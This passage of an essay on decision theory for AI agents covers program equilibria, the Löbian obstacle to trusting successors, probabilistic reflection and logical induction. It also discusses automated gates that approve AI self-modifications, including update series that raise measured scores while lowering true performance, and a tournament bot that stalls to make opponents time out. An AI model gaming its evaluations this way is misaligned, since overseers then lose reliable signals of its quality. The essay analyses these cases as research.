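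FairBot's definition also doesn't include payoffs. If we changed the table so that each player got 5 when both defected, two FairBots would still cooperate and get 3 each. A superrational player would compare the two outcomes and defect. In the program game, the programmer makes this comparison before the game begins.

CIMCIC comes closer to the twin's reasoning because it looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. But it still ignores the payoffs and has to examine its opponent's code. This last difference seems to disappear for programs that are exact copies, because a program that can read its own code and knows its opponent is a copy already has its opponent's code. The difference remains for people, who can't read their own code, and Hofstadter's friends weren't copies of each other.

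So FairBot replaces Hofstadter's idea instead of making it precise. It shows that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate without being exploited. This is a substantial result, but it answers a different question from Hofstadter's. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss copies and code-reading in separate sections. They say the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning system that cooperates with its copy.

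### A tournament with visible source code

Defenders of the program game also hoped it would fit real agents better than the classical game does. There is little evidence on whether it does. In 2013 a LessWrong contributor ran a tournament in which each of 21 programs played every other once. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

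The three highest-scoring programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner defected about 80 per cent of the time. Luck played a large part in the scores, so these results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Three entries always cooperated, which made them the same program in practice, but they scored 24, 26 and 28.

When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, those three entries averaged within a tenth of a point of each other. The winner fell to third and the runner-up to seventh. The new leader averaged 37.1 points and had cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated. Second place went to a program that had defected against everyone in the original tournament. So even with most of the luck removed, the top-scoring programs were not the ones that achieved mutual cooperation with other programs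 that carefully read their opponents' code.

We can learn little about FairBot from this, because to enter something like it, a contestant would have had to write a theorem prover that could reason within ten seconds about itself and other contestants' provers. Simulation was more practical, and one contributor suggested essentially the design that Oesterheld later analysed as the ε-grounded FairBot.

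The prize also changed the game. If a program ran out of time against a defector, it got 0 and the defector got 1, whereas if both defected they got 1 each. The program that led the reruns waited nine seconds before defecting, so that opponents that simulated it might run out of time. The delay earned it no extra points, but any opponent that timed out got one point less. This makes sense for a player who wants to finish first, but not for one playing a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's complaint about analysing the wrong game also applies to this experiment.

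### Language models as players

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a model read the opponent's program, write a program to play against it, and revise that program using its scores and tests of whether the code runs. They chose programs because a neural network's millions of parameters are too many and too hard to interpret for another network to use as input. They credit the idea to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented a study of language models in games with visible code at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

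Lin and colleagues report that their method solves several coordination games and a task in which players forage together on a grid. This is some evidence that program games needn't remain theoretical. But it doesn't show that models would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who have reached a good outcome in a coordination game have no temptation to defect. FairBot's guarantee against exploitation also no longer holds when a model estimates what a program will do instead of proving it.

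*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 experiment on the twin dilemma itself, in which researchers trained Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of it. In one version, two market vendors must each decide whether to hold or slash their prices, and Kimi is told that the other vendor is the same model reading the same text. Each vendor gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Holding therefore lowers a vendor's own score by one point and raises its copy's score by two.

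The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages $(7 - 8)/15$, or about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages $16/15$, or about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though every response would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

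The design builds in one answer to the twin dilemma. Because the copies have the same weights and the same prompt, they cooperate with the same probability $p$, though their individual choices can differ. Each pays $p$ points on average and receives $2p$, so its expected payoff is

$$-p + 2p = p.$$

The question "what should I do against my copy?" can be made exact in at least two ways. One is which probability of cooperating would be best for the model to have, and the answer is 1. Another is which move would be best for a single response, with the other responses fixed, and the answer is to defect. The training procedure uses the version about single responses, so it is unsurprising that Kimi learned to defect.

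Surprisingly, the model's answers to abstract questions changed too. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed in the opposite direction. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the original model answered yes in none of 20 samples, and the trained model did in 18.

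This result shows that the choice between two formal versions can have practical effects. An engineer who scores each response against the others has favored one answer to the twin dilemma, perhaps without noticing. The result is hardly evidence that causal decision theory is correct, since the model changed its answers because of how the researchers scored it. The researchers also made the effect as easy to observe as they could, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training, where few tasks resemble a game against a copy.

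## Whether a reasoner can trust its successor: the obstacle from Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it causes trouble for an agent that wants to hand its decisions to a *successor*, either a later version of itself or a new agent it builds. The informal question is what reason an agent could have to do this when it can't foresee the successor's decisions.

People often delegate decisions they can't work out in advance. A founder who appoints an abler director, for example, can't go through every choice the director will face. If she knew the best choice each time, she wouldn't need an abler director. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, make the same point about machines. Engineers might be able to verify that a military drone will obey its rules of engagement, but it would be much harder to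 verify a program that runs a whole war, because the program would have to come up with strategies nobody had considered. An agent that could check in advance what its successor would do in every situation would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this observation the *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about a smarter agent without working out all its choices beforehand *Vingean reflection*.

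### An agent that acts only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these *tiling* agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in a formal theory T and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. "Safe" can stand for whatever the designers want the agent to achieve or avoid. Suppose such an agent runs a dam and is considering whether to hand control to a successor that uses the same theory and rule but finds proofs faster. This ought to be the easiest kind of successor to approve.

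Handing over is itself an act, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe. The proof should go like this, where $b$ is any act the successor might take:

1. The agent knows the successor's rule, so T proves "if the successor does $b$, then T proves that $b$ is safe".
2. The agent wants to conclude "if the successor does $b$, then $b$ is safe".
3. To get there, it needs T to prove $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \to \mathrm{Safe}(b)$.
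4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$.

So the argument works only if T can already prove, without mentioning the successor, that every act the successor might take is safe. The agent would have to find all those proofs itself, and the point of having a successor was to avoid that. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

The result is strangest for acts that are obviously dangerous. Suppose $b$ is opening every gate of the dam at once, and T proves that $b$ is not safe. If T also proved the sentence in step 3, it would prove that it has no proof that $b$ is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if T is consistent. The agent can therefore prove that opening every gate is unsafe, but it can't prove that its successor won't find a proof that this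 is safe and then do it. The successor could find such a proof only if T were inconsistent, and in that case the agent's own decisions would be just as unreliable.

Restricting the successor to provably safe acts, and to building only agents with the same restriction, doesn't remove the obstacle. The agent already knows that its successor works this way, but it still can't infer that a provably safe act is safe. Any cautious rule will reject some safe acts, but this one rejects even an agent that follows the same rule.

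### A chain of three successors

The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every sentence $\varphi$. $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and $T_3$ extends $T_2$. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so do all of these theories.

| Agent | Reasons in | Strongest theory it can trust |
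|---|---|---|
| Original agent | $T_3$ | $T_2$ |
| First successor | $T_2$ | $T_1$ |
| Second successor | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| Third successor | $T_0$ | none of these |

The original agent knows that its successor will open a gate only if $T_2$ proves that this is safe. The original agent reasons in $T_3$, which has an axiom saying that if $T_2$ proves this is safe, then it is safe, so it can conclude that its successor will open a gate only when this is safe. The same reasoning applies when the successor builds a successor of its own, so the original agent doesn't have to consider later generations separately. The third successor reasons in Peano arithmetic and has no such axiom about Peano arithmetic, so it can't approve a fourth successor that also reasons in Peano arithmetic.

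An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can have a chain of a hundred successors. We could also combine all the theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$ into a single theory that proves that each of them can be trusted. An agent that reasons in this theory can choose how long the chain will be, but its successor must use a particular $T_n$, and can then have only $n$ successors after it.

The third successor may still run the dam well. But each generation has given up some mathematics that its predecessor accepted, even though nobody had found a flaw in that mathematics. An agent that expects to revise itself often would have to plan for this loss from the start.

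### Acting on what is assertible

One could change what the agent needs before it acts instead of weakening the theory. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine M that may perform some act once it has proved a sentence A in a theory S. M builds an assistant to search for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows what the result will be. M can get into the same position without an assistant if it proves that A has a proof but that proof is too long to write out.

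The obvious remedy is to let M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This takes care of both cases, but Weaver describes two others that it doesn't fix:

- M proves "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Each half would permit the act, but the whole sentence doesn't.
- M proves that for every number $n$ it can prove $A(n)$, but it can't prove that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$, which is what it needs in order to act.

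A theory would avoid the last problem if it always proved the general statement in such cases, but Weaver shows that no consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic does. Let S be such a theory, and let $A(n)$ be "$n$ does not code a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can prove that each $A(n)$ is provable in S. If $n$ codes no such proof, S can verify $A(n)$ by a finite check. If $n$ does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including $A(n)$. But S can't prove the general statement that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

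Weaver's solution uses *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not that justification is a proof in some fixed system. His axioms let M infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. They also let M infer "it is assertible that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$" from "each $A(n)$ is assertible". Weaver adds an axiom that the system's main axioms are assertible, then derives within the system that everything the system proves is assertible. If M may act whenever A is assertible, it can act on its assistant's report, and the solution also gives the right result in the other three cases.

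In this system, however, M can conclude from the report only that "the act is safe" is assertible, not that the act is safe. M can't have the general axiom "if A is assertible, then A", because a sentence meaning "this sentence is not assertible" would then produce a contradiction. Weaver's earlier systems included a weaker rule, which lets a reasoner conclude A once it has proved that A is assertible. He omits that rule here because it would complicate the result that everything the system proves is assertible. M also can't prove of any sentence, even "0 = 1", that it is not assertible, because all of Weaver's axioms would hold if every sentence were assertible. Weaver does prove that if S is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. This should reassure designers who already believe that S is sound, but M can't use the argument because it would need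 the soundness of S as a premise. Those designers therefore have better grounds for trusting the assistant than M has.

Weaver (2025) extends the approach in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*. He adds a truth predicate that applies to sentences of its own language and proves that the resulting system is consistent, but he no longer assumes that every grammatical sentence is meaningful.

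### A probability assignment that nearly describes itself

The founder of a firm doesn't need to be certain that she can trust her director, and an agent might also settle for a high probability that it can trust its successor. But an agent that reasons about its own probabilities faces a version of the liar paradox. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent language that can express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't.

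Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz looked for a way round this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They considered an assignment $\mathbb{P}$ that gives a probability to every sentence of a language, where the language includes a symbol $P$ that stands for $\mathbb{P}$ itself. They wanted it to satisfy the following principle for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$:

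$$\text{if } a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

In words, if the assignment gives $\varphi$ a probability strictly between $a$ and $b$, it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so. They proved that every consistent theory has an assignment that obeys the laws of probability, gives the theory's axioms probability 1 and satisfies this principle.

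To see how this avoids the paradox, let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.3". If G had a probability below 0.3, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact, and so to G, which is a contradiction. If G had a probability above 0.3, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. So G must have probability exactly 0.3. If the assignment also gave probability 1 to the statement that this value is *exactly* 0.3, it would have to give G probability 0. But the principle requires probability 1 only for statements that the value lies in a range, such as 0.2999 to 0.3001. Within every such range, the assignment can give a 30 per cent chance to the value being slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to its being 0.3 or higher.

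MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Truth remains undefinable, but a language can have a symbol for its own probabilities and describe them correctly to within an arbitrarily small margin. Christiano said he would have liked exact statements too, but was happy to accept the limitation. He added that he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes code.

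An early reader noticed that the theorem as printed was trivial, because it covered only sentences without the symbol $P$. An assignment that gave every such sentence probability 0 or 1 would have satisfied it. The printed statement was missing a single mark, and the proof did cover the intended sentences. The misprinted theorem looked like an answer to the informal question until somebody compared it with the purpose of the paper.

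The theorem doesn't solve the successor problem. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that a suitable assignment exists without giving a way to compute it. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he wrote that nobody had yet worked out whether an agent could use it to approve a successor.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they replace the requirement of proof with one about preferences. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if, given the opportunity to modify that agent, it doesn't prefer to do so.

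Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, with an act for every observation it might make. If a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because some other policy leads to the same behaviour without self-modification and is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

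In the other version, the agent chooses each act when it needs to. This fits the Vingean principle better, but the agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory in between but telling it each time which occasion it is. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability $r$, red is worth $5r$ on average and green is worth $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above 2/3. An agent that expects to press red both times can therefore keep doing so, even though it would choose to change itself into an agent that presses green.

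The main theorem rules out such failures of coordination by assumption. It concerns an agent that knows its later choices will follow from its decision rule but doesn't know what they will be. Under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some of these assumptions are severe. For example, each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as if it had already worked out which choice would be best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider this assumption close to a violation of the Vingean principle, and they present their results as preliminary sketches.

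The assumption about later choices also requires only "at least as well", so an agent that overestimates its later decisions can meet it and would then be content to leave them alone. The informal question was what grounds an agent could have for trusting its successor, but this definition can count an overconfident agent as trusting without supplying any grounds for that trust.

### Whether proof can stand in for trust

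The change-of-subject objection here is that the informal question is about well-founded confidence, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version is about proof. A founder choosing a director relies on the candidate's record and references, and perhaps on being able to dismiss the director later. Most people trust a calculator to do sums they haven't checked because calculators have worked before, and Löb's theorem is no obstacle to that trust. On this view, the obstacle arises because the model allows no evidence except proof.

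Soares and Fallenstein expected this objection. They concede that the results "may seem like artifacts of models rooted in formal logic", since practical agents will have to reason with uncertainty. They reply, among other things, that people use formal methods when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an agent about to create something smarter than itself also needs that reliability.

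In an online exchange, a defender of the formal work applied this reasoning to a computer emulation of a human brain that revises itself a billion times. If errors are independent, a 99 per cent chance that no revision goes wrong requires an error rate of about one in 100 billion per revision. The defender thought that only formally verified proofs could give a human that much confidence in most of the revisions, but said that a convincing case that the emulation could revise itself safely using ordinary human reasoning would weaken this position.

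This is a good argument for using proofs, but it doesn't show that proof can supply all the confidence an agent needs. A proof about the dam controller covers its program and the designers' model of the dam. If the model leaves out a crack in the wall, the proof won't reduce the chance of failure to one in 100 billion. The agent could also make fewer changes and test each one for longer.

Soares and Fallenstein also reply that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. This seems to conflict with Armstrong's observation, but the sentence G suggests how both could be right. An agent runs into a contradiction if it insists on knowing its own probabilities exactly, but not if it accepts a tiny margin of error. So self-reference causes difficulties for uncertain reasoners too, but they don't have to weaken their theory with each generation.

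*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives the defenders some further support. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers often model agents with standard logics of knowledge or belief, which satisfy the same three conditions that the proof of Löb's theorem uses for provability. Such a logic might include the axiom that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, which amounts to "if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". If the language also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem applies, and the logic proves a contradiction. The axiom that whatever the agent knows is true causes a similar problem. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle.

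The difficulty therefore extends beyond formal proof. But the standard logics describe an ideal agent that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and has no degrees of confidence, so they don't describe a founder choosing a director very well.

The defenders' most general argument is that idealized models supply concepts that practical work needs. Soares and Fallenstein compare their research to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a position doesn't determine the next move the way each step of a calculation determines the next step. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could search the whole tree, but trees and backtracking became basic concepts for chess programs.

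The comparison supports the use of impractical models, but Shannon's model already had the rules of chess right, and the two sides disagree about whether proof is as basic to trust as those rules are to chess. The critics seem right that the shrinking chain of theories comes from the model, since it disappears once the agent no longer needs certainty. But the difficulty the defenders point to remains, in another form, in the probabilistic version. Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent can judge how good its later decisions will be without knowing what they are, and the founder has to make the same kind of judgement about her director.

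### Approving successors by testing them

An agent that cannot prove its successor trustworthy could test it instead, and many current AI systems work roughly like this. A program proposes a change to itself, and an automated "gate", such as a set of tests or another model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any gate that always reaches a decision could accept all real improvements and nothing else.

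They show that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on some input, and outputting 1 would be an improvement. Someone then proposes a program that runs the gate on its own code and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it or 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this program, it has accepted one that is no better than the current program, and if it rejects the program, it has missed an improvement. Letting the gate toss coins and make mistakes up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and follow the majority.

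Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are classical and that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The result concerns a much stronger requirement than the informal question does. A founder who needs one reliable director doesn't have to recognize every good candidate, and a gate that rejects everything doubtful can be perfectly safe. The Löbian obstacle is a different limit, because it prevents even a cautious agent from approving a successor that follows the agent's own rule.

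Their results about limited testing are closer to the founder's problem. If the gate runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers a fixed number of candidates, it can find an improvement, as measured by those runs, whenever one exists. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For example, a gate that tests dam controllers over one simulated year might approve a series of versions that each produce more power in that year but wear out the turbines sooner than the last.

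## Uncertainty about mathematics and the logical induction criterion

An agent may know exactly which program its successor will run and still not know what that program will decide. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner hasn't worked out. Mathematicians often have it. Many are fairly confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, though nobody has proved it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write in *Logical Induction* (2016) that they were tempted to become more confident when Yitang Zhang proved a weaker bound on the gaps between primes. But they had no theory for working out how much more confident to be.

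### A bet on a distant digit

Suppose someone offers Bill a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. He has no computer and no time to calculate. Ten cents seems like a fair price, since there are ten possible digits and he knows nothing that favours any of them.

The standard theory of probability doesn't allow this price. One of its laws is that

$$\text{if } A \text{ implies } B, \text{ then } \Pr(A) \le \Pr(B).$$

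If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". Bill is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so he has to be certain about the digit too. If the digit isn't a 7, the claim that it is implies a contradiction, so he has to give it probability 0. The theory therefore allows Bill to pay only $1 or nothing, and he would have to do the calculation to find out which. Bayes' theorem doesn't help, because it describes how to learn from observations, and Bill could settle the question just by thinking for longer.

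The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He pointed out that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general, because the theory requires people to act on all the logical implications of what they know. Savage's example raises two questions, and most later formal work addresses the first: how much the person should pay for the bet before calculating, and whether to calculate at all.

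The usual defence of the laws of probability makes the problem worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose prices break these laws will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If the digit is a 4, anyone who has computed it can sell Bill his ticket for 10 cents and be sure of keeping the money. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. By this standard, Bill is as irrational for not having done a long calculation as he would be for contradicting himself.

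### Versions that failed

Nobody knew what would count as a solution, so researchers listed what a good reasoner should do and checked proposals against the list. Several precise proposals failed to meet it.

Hacking, and later Paul Christiano, relaxed the law above so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Bill may then pay 10 cents, but he may also pay 99 cents for a ticket on the digit being a 9, even if he has no reason to expect a 9. The relaxed law permits the sensible price but doesn't explain why it is sensible.

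One could instead require a reasoner's probabilities to obey all the usual laws in the limit, as its thinking time grows without end. Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what it means for probabilities of logical sentences to be coherent, and in 2012 Abram Demski described a program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. But this condition is too weak on its own. A reasoner could meet it despite being certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1, as long as it corrected itself after running the program. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that the two claims can't both be true.

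Gaifman had also proposed that if a general statement such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is true, a reasoner who sees more and more instances of it should approach certainty about it. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues supported this condition and defined an attractive assignment of probabilities to logical sentences. Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no program can approximate that assignment, which is a serious defect because the original question was about people who don't have time to calculate. No computable method can both satisfy Gaifman's condition and be coherent in the limit. Both requirements sound reasonable in ordinary language, and it took a proof to show that they conflict for a computable reasoner.

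Another idea was to adapt Solomonoff induction by treating the truth values of all sentences as a sequence to predict and adding another axiom of Peano arithmetic to the evidence each day. But Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and a reasoner who gave each one an independent 50 per cent chance of being true would give twenty of them together less than one chance in a million. Solomonoff's method is more sophisticated, but the probability it gives to all the listed axioms also approaches zero as the list grows, so its probabilities given those axioms may be unreliable.

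People could recognize some good and bad reasoning about mathematics before they had a theory of it. They rejected these proposals on that basis, not because any of them was imprecise.

### Prices that nobody can exploit forever

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI kept the idea of a Dutch book but limited the bookmaker. In their model, a slow process lists theorems as it finds proofs. On day $n$, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A *market* is a computable rule that gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 on each day. A ticket on a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents 75 per cent confidence that the sentence is true.

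A *trader* is a strategy that buys and sells tickets each day at that day's prices and can use all the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to compute its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial, such as $n^3$.

Each way of assigning true and false to sentences gives a trader's holdings a value. We consider only the assignments that the theorems listed so far don't rule out by simple logic. The trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all assignments still open on those days, its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*.

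Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents. A trader buys one ticket a day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10.

| End of day | Tickets held | Total paid | Lowest possible net worth | Highest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its gains grow forever, so it exploits the market. If the theory never settled the sentence, the same strategy would leave the trader anywhere between $500 down and $500 up after 1,000 days. Its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

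A trader can also profit from tickets that never pay out. Suppose the theory proves that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either. A trader who buys ten tickets on one at 20 cents and ten on the other at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader exploits it.

Now suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" rises to $1 after day 1,000, so the trader's profit stops growing at $500. Since this profit is finite, the trader hasn't exploited the market, even though the market underpriced a simple theorem for 990 days after the proof appeared.

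### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of theorems. Setting the prices is hard because they have to account for trades that themselves depend on the prices. For example, a sentence can be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys one ticket when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise will profit at every possible price.

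The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must therefore do neither at some price in between. For example, suppose that at price $p$ (in dollars) one trader orders $0.6 - p$ tickets and another orders $0.5(0.9 - p)$, where a negative order is a sale. At 70 cents the first sells a tenth of a ticket and the second buys a tenth, so their combined order is zero.

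When a trader deals in many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing. The trader can't profit at those prices, whichever sentences are true. The algorithm approximates them by searching through finite lists of prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, the trader never gains more than $1 in total.

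This defeats one trader whose strategy the algorithm knows. To defeat all the efficient ones, the algorithm combines them into a single trader:

1. It lists every program together with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. It gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars and scales down any order that could lose more than that. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains.
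3. It adds up the orders, giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to the $k$th trader with budget $b$. The $k$th trader joins on day $k$, so the sum is always finite.

If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

### What the prices learn

Most of the main theorems are proved by supposing that a market lacks some desirable property and then describing a trader that would get rich from the defect.

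Under the logical induction criterion, the price of each sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. They are $1 for theorems, $0 for sentences the theory refutes, and strictly between the two for sentences it can't settle.

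Demski's program was already coherent in the limit. What is new is that a logical inductor's prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be a series of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove. Then the price of the $n$th theorem on the $n$th day approaches $1:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1.$$

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once, and each successive input takes enormously longer to run. Let $\varphi_n$ be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. If the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the program to finish, collect at least 5 cents of profit and repeat, never risking more than $1. So the price must eventually stop falling below 95 cents, and the same argument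 works for 99 cents. The prices of the separate claims "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" also approach a total of $1, even while nobody can tell which claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them, though he could not prove the later ones.

The theorem closest to Bill's bet concerns sequences that look random. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no efficient trader can keep up by direct calculation. Using the $n$th digit on day $n$ wouldn't work, because an efficient trader has time to compute it. Let $\varphi_n$ be "the digit at the $n$th of these positions is a 7". Suppose 10 per cent of these sentences are true, and no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick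 out an infinite part of the series where the proportion is different. Then the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. Nobody has proved that π behaves this way, but it seems very plausible.

Calibration is harder to define than it sounds. Informally, about 80 per cent of the statements to which a reasoner assigns a probability of 80 per cent should be true. But a reasoner can cheat by assigning 80 per cent to some statements it knows are true, to offset its overconfidence in others. A good reasoner can also appear badly calibrated. Suppose that sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and that for each group, one unpredictable digit of π decides whether all its sentences are true or all are false. The right probability for each sentence is 50 per cent, but if a group of a billion turns out to be true, the reasoner's probabilities will have been too low a billion times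 in a row.

The theorems allow for both problems. If infinitely many sentences have prices near 80 cents, and the proportion of them that are true settles, it settles near 80 per cent. More generally, if an efficient method picks out part of the series, and the amount by which the prices there are too high or too low on average settles, it settles at zero. For the groups above, where the proportion of truths keeps swinging, this ensures only that the average error keeps coming back close to zero.

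A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later prices. If $f(n)$ is some later day and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the estimate implied by the prices on day $n$, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \to 0.$$

So, in the long run, today's price matches today's estimate of the later price. Another theorem is, roughly, that if we suppose the later price will be above 95 cents, today's estimate that the sentence is true is at least 95 per cent. The exact theorem avoids a sharp cut-off because of sentences such as "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so trusting the price would be a mistake.

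The prices of such self-referential sentences are stable. If each day's sentence says that its own price that day is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents and end up so close that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it. The 2013 theorem on probabilistic logic dealt with the sentence G in a similar way, but here a program can compute the prices. This is some progress on the successor problem, although a logical inductor only makes predictions and doesn't choose what to build.

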